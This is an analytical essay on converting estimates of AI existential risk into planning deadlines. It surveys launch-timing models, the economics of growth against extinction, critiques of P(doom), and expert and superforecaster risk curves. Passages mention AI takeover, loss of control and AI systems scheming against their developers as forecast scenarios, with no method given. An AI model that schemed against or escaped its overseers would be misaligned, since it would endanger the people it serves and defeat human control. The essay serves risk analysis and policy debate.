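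Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the view sociopathic and said it settles the answer before any modelling begins. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, so a view that counts all future people equally is even further from how societies decide. Habryka responded that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and the models have no setting for a person who cares about the future somewhat but not overwhelmingly.

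A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tried such a setting. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about their own lives do best to wait eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, and the launch risk would be about 6% instead of 19%. If they would give up half, they could wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter tried. The advice to launch early therefore holds only if people give future generations almost no weight.

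### Who gets to decide

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that the models reflect what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He also notes that in some cases the paper favours an immediate launch at a 95% risk. It does so only where safety never improves and later years count fully. If the risk fell by even 0.1% a year, the best wait would be about 17 years.

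Häggström's other main complaint is that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. In the surgery comparison, the patient chooses whether to have the operation, whereas a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused it.

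Under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch depends heavily on how long a person has left to live. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left does best by waiting about four months, while someone with sixty years left does best by waiting almost thirteen years. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best date earlier. But a calculation of average life expectancy doesn't give the person with ten years left any right to take the risk on behalf of the person with sixty.

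Bostrom doesn't seem to have answered Häggström directly, but he discussed the question in his reply to Kulveit. He wrote that people can study the consequences of each choice without settling who ought to make it. He also expects the processes that decide the outcome not to be fully legitimate, so what matters is how various people might nudge the outcome. This defends the analysis but doesn't answer the demand for consent.

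Häggström suspects that Bostrom will disown the policy while others use the paper to support it. The paper states that its analysis supports no particular policy, and it lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research underground or becoming a permanent ban. But it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without limiting the claim to the person-affecting view, and a policymaker who read only the abstract could easily miss how much the analysis depends on that view.

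### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones similarly asks how long society should keep using AI if it might make people much richer but might also kill everyone. His business school, Stanford GSB, describes a simple version in which AI brings very rapid growth and a 1% chance each year of ending the world. If growth is 10% a year, 40 years of it would make people about fifty times richer but carry a 33% chance of extinction.

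Whether that is a good bet depends on how much people gain from extra consumption. Economists often assume log utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Under this assumption, Jones finds that the gains can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. Stopping after 40 years is optimal if a year of life today is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. After 40 years, the well-being added by another year of growth equals the expected loss from another 1% risk of extinction.

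The answer changes sharply if well-being has a ceiling. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and it equals 1 for log utility. If γ is 2, the same example ends after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Even infinite wealth would then make life only a sixth better than today, so nobody should accept more than a 14% risk for it. Jones concludes that people whose γ is 2 or more should be very cautious, and extends this conclusion to a singularity, in which growth becomes explosive, provided that well-being has a ceiling.

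The log-utility case also has the odd consequence that making AI safer would lead people to accept more total risk, because they would use it for much longer. If the yearly risk were 0.5% instead of 1%, society would do best to keep using AI for 140 years, and the total risk would rise to 50%. By the end of that period, incomes would have grown more than a million-fold, and few people would expect each further doubling to matter as much as the first.

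Longer lives can justify far more risk than greater wealth can, because a fourth television adds little to a person's well-being, while an extra decade of healthy life may be worth almost as much as the one before it. If AI doubled life expectancy and changed nothing else, someone who valued all years equally would accept up to a 50% risk. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Jones's model favours explosive growth over safety only if utility is close to logarithmic or people expect large gains in life expectancy. Bostrom's high figures result from the second condition, since the reward in his models is mostly extra years of life.

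Even if a large risk is worth taking, it can still be worth spending heavily to reduce it. A patient who would accept a 30% chance of dying in surgery still has good reason to pay for a better surgeon. Jones estimated in 2025 that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI would be worthwhile. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that society invests far too little in AI safety, even with log utility.

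## The view that these numbers should not be converted

Whether people plan by the 10% date, the whole curve or what is lost by waiting, they start from someone's probability of catastrophe, and critics of the conversion object to that starting point. Some argue that the risk depends on what people do, so a single figure doesn't describe any particular future. Others think a date wouldn't change anyone's plans, or that the estimates are too unreliable to use.

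### A risk that depends on what people do

Eliezer Yudkowsky says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up "AI timelines" at parties, only for them to start trading P(doom) instead. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces remarks in which he compares the number's social role to that of an astrological sign. He adds that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that forcing an intuition into a number may distort it. He gave similar advice in 2008, writing, "Numbers should come from numbers."

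His most important complaint about calculating a deadline is that the risk depends on people's actions. Suppose the cumulative risk rises by two percentage points a year if AI companies race each other, and by half a point a year if they coordinate. With a 5% limit, the deadline is two and a half years away if they race and ten if they coordinate. Someone who thinks racing and coordination equally likely would average the two rates and calculate a deadline of four years, which is wrong in both cases.

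Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they think would prevent extinction than for their P(doom). One reader answered that if AGI requires models many times larger than today's, the policy is a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a treaty between the United States and China. If AGI can be trained for less than $50 million, this reader thinks there may be no policy that works. A P(doom) alone would not have shown how much this person's view depends on the cost of training.

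Other readers found the question hard to answer. One asked whose policy it meant, and why a single policy had to be sufficient when several partial ones might work together. Another pointed out that every policy leaves some probability of extinction, and asked whether "prevent" meant reducing it to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Answering Yudkowsky's question therefore requires choosing an acceptable limit on risk, as setting a deadline does. Both also use the same risk curves, one for each policy. The deadline is the date when a chosen policy's curve reaches the limit, and the answer to Yudkowsky's question is the least demanding policy whose curve never reaches it.

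One commenter in the thread argues that anyone working to prevent an AI takeover needs at least a rough model of how likely it is. The commenter constantly compares the risk if AI systems scheme against their developers with the risk if they don't, and considers how a three-year lead for a responsible company would change the risk. Without such comparisons, it would be hard to choose between a project that helps careful companies and one that helps in a reckless race. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason to reject an unconditional P(doom), but people can still calculate a deadline if they state the course of action it assumes.

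### Forecasts that already assume a response

A forecast of overall risk has to allow for the chance that governments step in. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk rises by two percentage points a year while nobody acts, and that there is an 80% chance a treaty will end the danger a year from now. The cumulative risk is then 2% after the first year and rises by 0.4 points a year after that, reaching 5% after eight and a half years. If a government concludes from this that it has eight and a half years and postpones the treaty, the risk reaches 5% after two and a half years. The forecast was reasonable when it was made, but it depended on the 80% chance of a treaty within a year, which the postponement removed.

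Because of this circularity, an overall forecast can't be treated as the time available for a response. The deadline has to come from a forecast of what would happen without the response, and that scenario is harder to define for AI than for other dangers. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) explains why. A forecaster can leave out human activity when the danger is an asteroid, and can assume for climate change that businesses carry on as usual without trying to cut emissions. But there is no AI without human activity, and companies that carry on as usual also make their systems more controllable, because customers want products that do what they ask. The reader concludes that a probabilistic approach to AI risk is "entirely useless".

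Assuming present-day methods doesn't fully solve the problem either. The post that reproduces Yudkowsky's remarks suggests asking for the risk if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. A commenter objects that its builders will use the techniques available at the time, so this figure could drastically overestimate the danger.

Still, "entirely useless" goes too far, because a forecaster can specify a baseline, such as companies continuing to spend the same share of their budgets on safety and governments adding no restrictions. The choice of baseline is partly arbitrary, but readers can see what the deadline assumes. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* counts society's reaction to future AI among the great unknowns. A stated baseline removes this source of uncertainty by replacing a guess about the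 reaction with an assumption.

### Whether a date would change anyone's plans

The LessWrong thread that produced the proposal to convert P(doom) into a deadline was partly about a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. One participant didn't care about differences of this size, arguing that nobody will stop the race to AGI or stop worrying about it because doom comes a year earlier or later. The participant would be more interested in a prediction that, if it failed by the end of 2028, would mean "we are basically fine for the next century".

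Another participant agreed that small changes in timing are meaningless, but wrote that an order-of-magnitude change "has implication on how I spend my remaining life". A twofold change can also affect plans. Suppose that one forecast gives a 15% chance of full automation during the two years 2027 and 2028, another gives 30%, and the hazard is constant in each. The chance of automation reaches 10% after about 16 months on the lower forecast and after seven months on the higher one. Someone who wants to finish a one-year project before then has time on the lower forecast but not on the higher one. The difference doesn't matter for a project that takes a month or a decade.

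In another discussion, someone asked what anyone would do differently if the risk from AI were 10% instead of 1% or 2%. They also asked how an attempt to deflect an asteroid would depend on which of those was its chance of hitting the Earth. Another participant pointed out that the same reasoning would make 0.01% equivalent to 90%, and that the probability also affects how much effort should go to AI instead of pandemics. The questioner was unconvinced, and knew of no public strategy for dealing with AI within ten years, whatever the probability.

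The asteroid comparison leaves out the effect of probability on time. Astronomers can calculate the date of a possible impact, so a 1% chance and a 10% chance leave the same amount of time to build a deflector. An AI catastrophe has no such date, so the deadline has to be set another way, such as the point when cumulative risk reaches 1%. If the hazard is constant, a 1% risk over ten years puts that deadline ten years away, while a 10% risk over the same period puts it less than a year away.

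Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that people spend far too much time on dates. In Elmore's view, they have known for at least two years that the risk is too high and too close, and should be working on solutions. If every new forecast changes someone's plans, Elmore thinks the plans were probably too fragile. Elmore has watched people abandon a promising project because it might not pay off fully until 2029, spend months looking for a faster one, and end up with something worse. They treat work unfinished by the median forecast date for AGI as worthless, even though some of its benefits come earlier and AGI may arrive later.

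One respondent agreed that people rely too much on the median, but argued that forecasts had drawn the attention of people in government who would otherwise have worried about something else. Elmore answered that dates cause panic and make it easy for people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence.

Elmore's judgement that the danger is "too close" is already a rough conversion of risk into time. More precision adds little for someone who would campaign for a pause whatever the date, but even that person may need some precision. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and AGI is three years away, a campaigner may do better to ask for something quicker. The objection that dates change nothing therefore holds only for some people's decisions.

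### Whether the estimates are reliable enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the numbers themselves. They argue that a government has to justify any restriction on people's freedom to those who lose by it, and that nobody can justify any existing estimate of existential risk from AI in that way.

Insurers can justify their estimates of accident risk with records of similar drivers, but Narayanan and Kapoor find no set of past events similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. Animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, for example, provide no evidence about whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to calculate how large an impact would ruin agriculture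 worldwide. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no comparable theory exists. Estimates of it therefore rest on personal judgement, and in a 2022 tournament a high estimate from AI experts was at least 100 times a low one from trained forecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's track record, which people sometimes treat as a reason to trust them, can't reveal a habit of exaggerating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event, so their forecasts differ for only 1% of events. On those events, the truthful forecaster's expected advantage is of the order of 0.01 under the logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters for giving a high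 probability to what then happens. Averaged over all events, the advantage is of the order of 0.01², or 0.0001.

Luck changes the score on a single event by far more than that. Detecting such a small advantage takes about a hundred million forecasts, because the number needed grows with one over the square of the advantage. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it takes about a trillion.

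This calculation doesn't show that the risk from AI is small. It also matters less for large estimates, because enough comparable events would soon expose a forecaster who said 20% whenever the true probability was 1%. AI extinction has no comparable events, so their absence is the stronger part of the argument.

Hickman (2024), then working at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a forecast, and Hickman asks how large the increase would be. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers argued similarly that if the risk is so uncertain, nobody can be confident that restrictions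 would make it worse.

An example in Hickman's reply shows another advantage of numbers, apparently by accident. A person estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happens, the person will raise the catastrophe estimate to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have found the contradiction if the person had said only that the risk was tiny and that an attack would make it more worrying.

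Hickman also defends forecasts of events with few precedents. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45% by 28 January and rose to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. Hickman picked this one successful forecast, and invasions have happened many times, so it is weak evidence that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction. It better supports her claim that changes in a forecast can be informative.

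The strongest reply, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, is that ignorance about a danger is not evidence of safety. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a disastrous pandemic was unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly, though they couldn't say what would stop the virus. The conditions for a pandemic were already in place, and the AI Futures Project argues that governments should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for certainty. It also denies that other risks have objective probabilities. For example, two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold.

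Governments already regulate dangers whose probability they can only guess. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives climate change, pandemics and genetic modification as examples. It describes a widely held view that regulators facing a nontrivial risk of catastrophe may use "maximin", choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin can justify precautions without a precise probability, but someone still has to judge that the risk is more than trivial. It can't produce a deadline, because it doesn't use the curve.

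The unreliability of the estimates is a strong objection to setting a single official deadline, but it doesn't rule out calculating deadlines for other uses. If the hazard is constant and the limit on cumulative risk is 5%, a 20% risk over a century gives a deadline in 23 years, and a 1% risk gives one in about 510 years. A government could hardly justify a costly law to its opponents by picking a date from that range. Private planners don't owe the public the same explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may be useful to them. A foundation, for instance, could calculate a deadline for each estimate and fund work suited to several of them.

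Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their view of the probabilities, writing in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that such figures "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they allow that precautionary restrictions are sometimes warranted, but say these need a stronger justification than measures against proven harms. They prefer to build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, through measures such as screening synthetic biology orders and testing the computer security of hospitals and power grids. These measures would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. But they are aimed mainly at people who misuse AI, and the AI Futures Project objects that such defences fail if the defenders' own AI is misaligned.

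In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They want resilience to become central, with alignment as one defence among several. They also plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, as an early warning that AI might begin to improve itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Such a warning can replace a forecast only if it leaves enough time to put a remedy into use.

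## What shape the forecasts imply

Probabilities for the same AI catastrophe by several dates show when forecasters expect the danger to come, which a single P(doom) can't. For example, the risk by 2030 and the risk by 2050 give the average hazard rate between those years.

### Three dates from an expert panel

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the ninth round of the institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) about catastrophes that AI might cause. The panel had 277 experts in its second round, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025). More than half of them were economists or worked at policy think tanks, and 63 were computer scientists.

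The event is a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate probabilities for slow AI progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. The table shows the median probabilities and the hazard rates they imply if "by 2030" means by the end of that year.

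| Period | Slow: risk by end of period | Slow: hazard per year | Rapid: risk by end of period | Rapid: hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.08% | 0.018% | 1% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 1% | 0.046% | 5% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 2% | 0.020% | 10% | 0.11% |

With a 1% limit, the deadline is the end of 2030 if progress is rapid and the end of 2050 if it is slow. With a 5% limit, it is 2050 if progress is rapid and some time after 2100 if it is slow. The next four years of AI progress could therefore move the deadline by decades, even if the limit stays the same.

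In both curves, half of the century's risk comes after 2050, and the risk isn't concentrated in the next few years. Under rapid progress, the hazard stays level until 2050 and then halves, while under slow progress it more than doubles after 2030 and then falls back.

That is surprising for the rapid scenario, where AI is as good as the best humans by 2030 but nine tenths of the century's risk comes later. If the danger came all at once with AGI, the curve would be almost flat after 2030. The experts seem to expect either a state risk that lasts for decades or a long wait between human-level AI and AI that could kill hundreds of millions of people. But 1%, 5% and 10% also look like round guesses, and hazard rates calculated from them can't be any more precise.

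Combining the two scenarios into a single curve requires a probability for each. In 2025, the average expert on the panel gave 23% for rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented this as a probability, but the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after critics pointed out the difference. If 23% is still about right as a probability, and every other outcome is as safe as slow progress, the combined risk reaches 1% in 2039. These forecasts probably imply an earlier date, because moderate progress is presumably more dangerous than slow progress.

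The forecasts also include the remedies the experts expect. Some experts wrote that smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If these remedies halve the hazard after 2030, the rapid curve would reach 5% in 2040 without them, instead of 2050, and the deadline should be the earlier date.

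Warning events do look likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If it happens, they saw a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. The implied hazard is about 3% a year until 2031, 5% from then until 2035, and 4% after that. Such an event is far more likely than the catastrophe in either scenario, so it would probably come first.

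In other surveys, lowering the bar for catastrophe changes the estimates just as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" there almost certainly means something much milder than the deaths of a tenth of humanity, which the LEAP experts gave at most a 1% chance by 2030.

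### Two deadlines from one survey

People who work on AI safety expect more danger than the LEAP experts do, and expect AGI sooner. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field, and published the answers of the 59 who gave permission. The median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the 48 people who also gave a date for a 25% chance had a median of 2030. AGI meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

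The organisers asked for the risk by only one date, so the shape of the curve has to be assumed. If the hazard is constant, it is 0.38% a year, and the cumulative risk reaches 10% in 2053. If instead all the risk comes when AGI arrives, and AGI is certain to arrive before 2100, the risk given AGI is 25%. The cumulative risk then reaches 10% when the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 40%, around 2032. The two assumptions therefore give deadlines about twenty years apart from the same answers.

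How the risk is spread over time can matter as much as its size. Half of the respondents gave a risk between 14% and 50%. Someone who puts the risk at 14% and thinks it all comes with AGI would have until 2037 to solve alignment and keep the risk within a 10% limit, assuming AGI's arrival follows a log-normal curve through the survey's two median dates. So would someone who puts the risk at 50% and thinks the hazard is constant.

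The time left also depends on when AGI arrives. In LEAP's eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. With this timing, a total risk of 25% that comes entirely with AGI reaches 10% around 2046. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which should make its dates earlier, so the two groups disagree by more than the gap between their dates.

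The LEAP dates may be too late. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take human experts up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours, about twice the record when the survey opened. This is some evidence that AGI will come earlier than the experts think, though one fast result doesn't show that it will come decades earlier.

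The safety leaders' 25% also includes risks other than AI, because the question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause. One respondent put most of their probability on events such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. For a scenario with rapid progress, the LEAP experts attributed about two thirds of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI. If the same share applies to the safety leaders' 25%, the risk from AI is about 17%, and the deadlines for a 10% limit move from 2032 to 2035 and from 2053 to 2069.

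### Medians from separate questions

A curve drawn through medians may not match anyone's beliefs. Suppose three people estimate the risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The first says 1%, 2% and 30%, the second 0%, 10% and 12%, and the third 3%, 4% and 5%. The medians are 1%, 4% and 12%, which is a possible curve, but none of the three believes it.

Combining medians from different questions can introduce further error, because the answers may be related. In the safety leaders' survey, people who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). In a hypothetical group, half the people are certain that AGI will arrive by 2031 and give a conditional risk of 40%, while the other half are certain that it will arrive in 2045 and give 10%. Multiplying the average risk of 25% by the average chance of AGI by 2031, which is 50%, gives a risk of 12.5% by 2031. Averaging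 the individual curves gives 20%, because the people who expect AGI sooner also expect it to be more dangerous.

The safety leaders are also an unusual group. One critic of the survey objected that the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, gave them essays by prominent members of the same circle to read, and then reported their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that this circle represents about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser agreed that the event selected for such views, but thought many attendees had formed their opinions before reading the essays.

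Another critic pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. The sample therefore probably leans towards early AGI dates as well as high risk estimates, and both make the estimated deadline earlier. A third critic thought the survey mixed the field's few real leaders with many other people, and wanted it to include more of the strongest dissenters. With 59 respondents, a few more sceptics could have moved the median noticeably.

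### One person's range for superintelligence

Half of the safety leaders put their 50% date for AGI between 2031 and 2036. That range shows how much their best guesses differ, not how uncertain each leader is. Each may be far less sure than the range suggests.

The AI Futures Project publishes full probability distributions for individual forecasters. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Eli Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

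With a range that wide, the deadline depends almost entirely on the conditional risk. Suppose two people accept Kokotajlo's range and set a 10% limit on the risk of catastrophe. If one thinks superintelligence would certainly be fatal, the deadline is 2027, when the chance that superintelligence has arrived reaches 10%. If the other puts the conditional risk at 11%, the deadline is roughly 2195, when that chance reaches 90%.

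The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, published in August 2026, have slightly earlier dates. According to figures quoted in a reader's comment on the update, Kokotajlo now gives AI that matches top human experts a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, with a median of November 2028. The median was 2030 in the forecast that Ord divided by presidential term.

The ranges widen as the milestones get harder. One of the methods Kokotajlo combines extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Its 80% range is about four and a half years wide for AI that fully automates coding and over nine years wide for a superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters also widen some of the model's results by hand. For Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, the model put the chance of automated coding at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% because they seemed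 too confident.

All these dates are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. That makes them a better basis for a deadline than forecasts that already include a slowdown.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about the same three dates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants worked in teams, tried to persuade one another and revised their forecasts. The EA Forum summary of the results gives separate medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The tournament defined catastrophe as LEAP did, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

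| Forecast of AI risk | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly hazard, 2031–2050 | Yearly hazard, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |

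The AI experts' 2022 curve for catastrophe is close to the LEAP experts' 2026 curve for rapid progress, except before 2030, where the LEAP figure is almost three times as high. The forecasts came from different people, and those from 2022 didn't assume rapid progress. Still, with a 1% limit, the deadline is 2033 on the 2022 curve, eleven years after the forecast, and the end of 2030 on the LEAP curve.

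Superforecasters placed more of the risk of extinction late in the century than they did the risk of catastrophe. About a third of the century's catastrophe risk fell before 2051, but only 8% of its extinction risk did. They argued, among other things, that people in remote places would be hard to kill. Doing so might take a much more capable AI than killing a tenth of the population would. A limit on catastrophe risk and a limit on extinction risk can therefore give different deadlines, even after allowing for the lower overall risk of extinction.

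A follow-up survey asked how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so they expected two thirds of the risk to come after 2100. The AI experts' medians were 6% and 7%, so they expected about six sevenths of it to come before 2100. The superforecasters' answers roughly fit a state risk and the experts' a transition risk, although the question covered extinction from any cause and only 23 AI experts answered it.

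A group of 22 people who spent longer arguing about AI risk remained even further apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If the hazard is constant over 75 years, the worried group's risk reaches 1% in less than three and a half years. The sceptics' risk stays below 1% this century however the hazard is spread over time, because their total is only 0.12%.

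By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and that both underestimated AI progress. If the danger depends on capability, their risk curves probably rise too late. But success on short-term questions doesn't show who is right about extinction, and faster progress could also produce better defences.

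### Estimates for the next ten years

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

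If the cumulative risk is exactly 10% by September 2036 and the hazard is constant, the cumulative risk reaches 1% in 2027 and 5% in 2031. Hubinger said more than 10%, so these dates are the latest that a constant hazard allows. If the hazard instead rises with the square of time and the cumulative risk by September 2036 is still 10%, it reaches 5% in 2034.

Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, but a constant hazard that gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in a decade would give 65% in a century. Unless he would accept a figure that high, he must expect the hazard to fall later, perhaps because people solve alignment or stop building more capable systems.

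Hubinger's figure is also far above the LEAP experts' medians. On their curve for rapid progress, the chance that AI kills more than 10% of people by September 2036 is about 2%. His probability is about five times as high, for a much worse event.

Other safety researchers think the early risk is mostly of losing control, with deaths following later. Buck Shlegeris has estimated about a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to human extinction. Together, these figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction, close to Hubinger's 10%, but Greenblatt allows up to 300 years for it to happen. The deadline for solving alignment depends on the takeover. If the 35% risk over ten years comes from a constant hazard, the chance of a takeover reaches a 10% limit in about two and a half years.

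Paul Christiano long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. He now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He gave no number, so his statement doesn't set a deadline, but it does place some of the risk early on the curve.

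Two other estimates in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) have no date, so they can't be placed on a curve. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

### The same question in different words

Much of the difference between forecasts may come from the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey conducted for the research group AI Impacts in the autumn of 2023. It covered 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

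The survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half estimated the chance that it would happen within fixed numbers of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers before any processing.

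| Subject | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20, 90% after 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| All occupations | 10% after 40 years, 50% after 70, 90% after 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The survey randomly assigned each researcher a wording, so the groups should have had similar beliefs. Yet their forecasts reach a 10% chance after 5, 10, 40 or 50 years, depending on the wording. Someone who sets a 5% limit and puts the conditional risk at 50% would take that date as the deadline, which could be as early as 2028 or as late as 2073, counting from the survey.

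Nobody knows which wording better reflects what the researchers believe. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so automating every task should automate every occupation at about the same time. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through particular jobs may have made people more cautious, or that some may have imagined companies actually replacing workers, even though the question was only whether they could. Also, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

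AI Impacts combines the two halves by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. For tasks, this gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For occupations, the dates are 2037 and 2116. Switching from tasks to occupations would move a planner's deadline by ten years if they used the 10% date and by 69 years if they used the median.

The choice between mean and median matters most at the early end of the forecasts, which a low limit depends on. If nine people give a 0% chance by 2040 and one gives 60%, the mean is 6% and the median is zero. Adamczewski found throughout the survey that the mean gave earlier dates than the median at low probabilities and later dates at high ones. He used the median in his own summary but had very little confidence that it was better. With a low limit, then, a worried minority largely determines the date under the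 mean but has little effect on it under the median.

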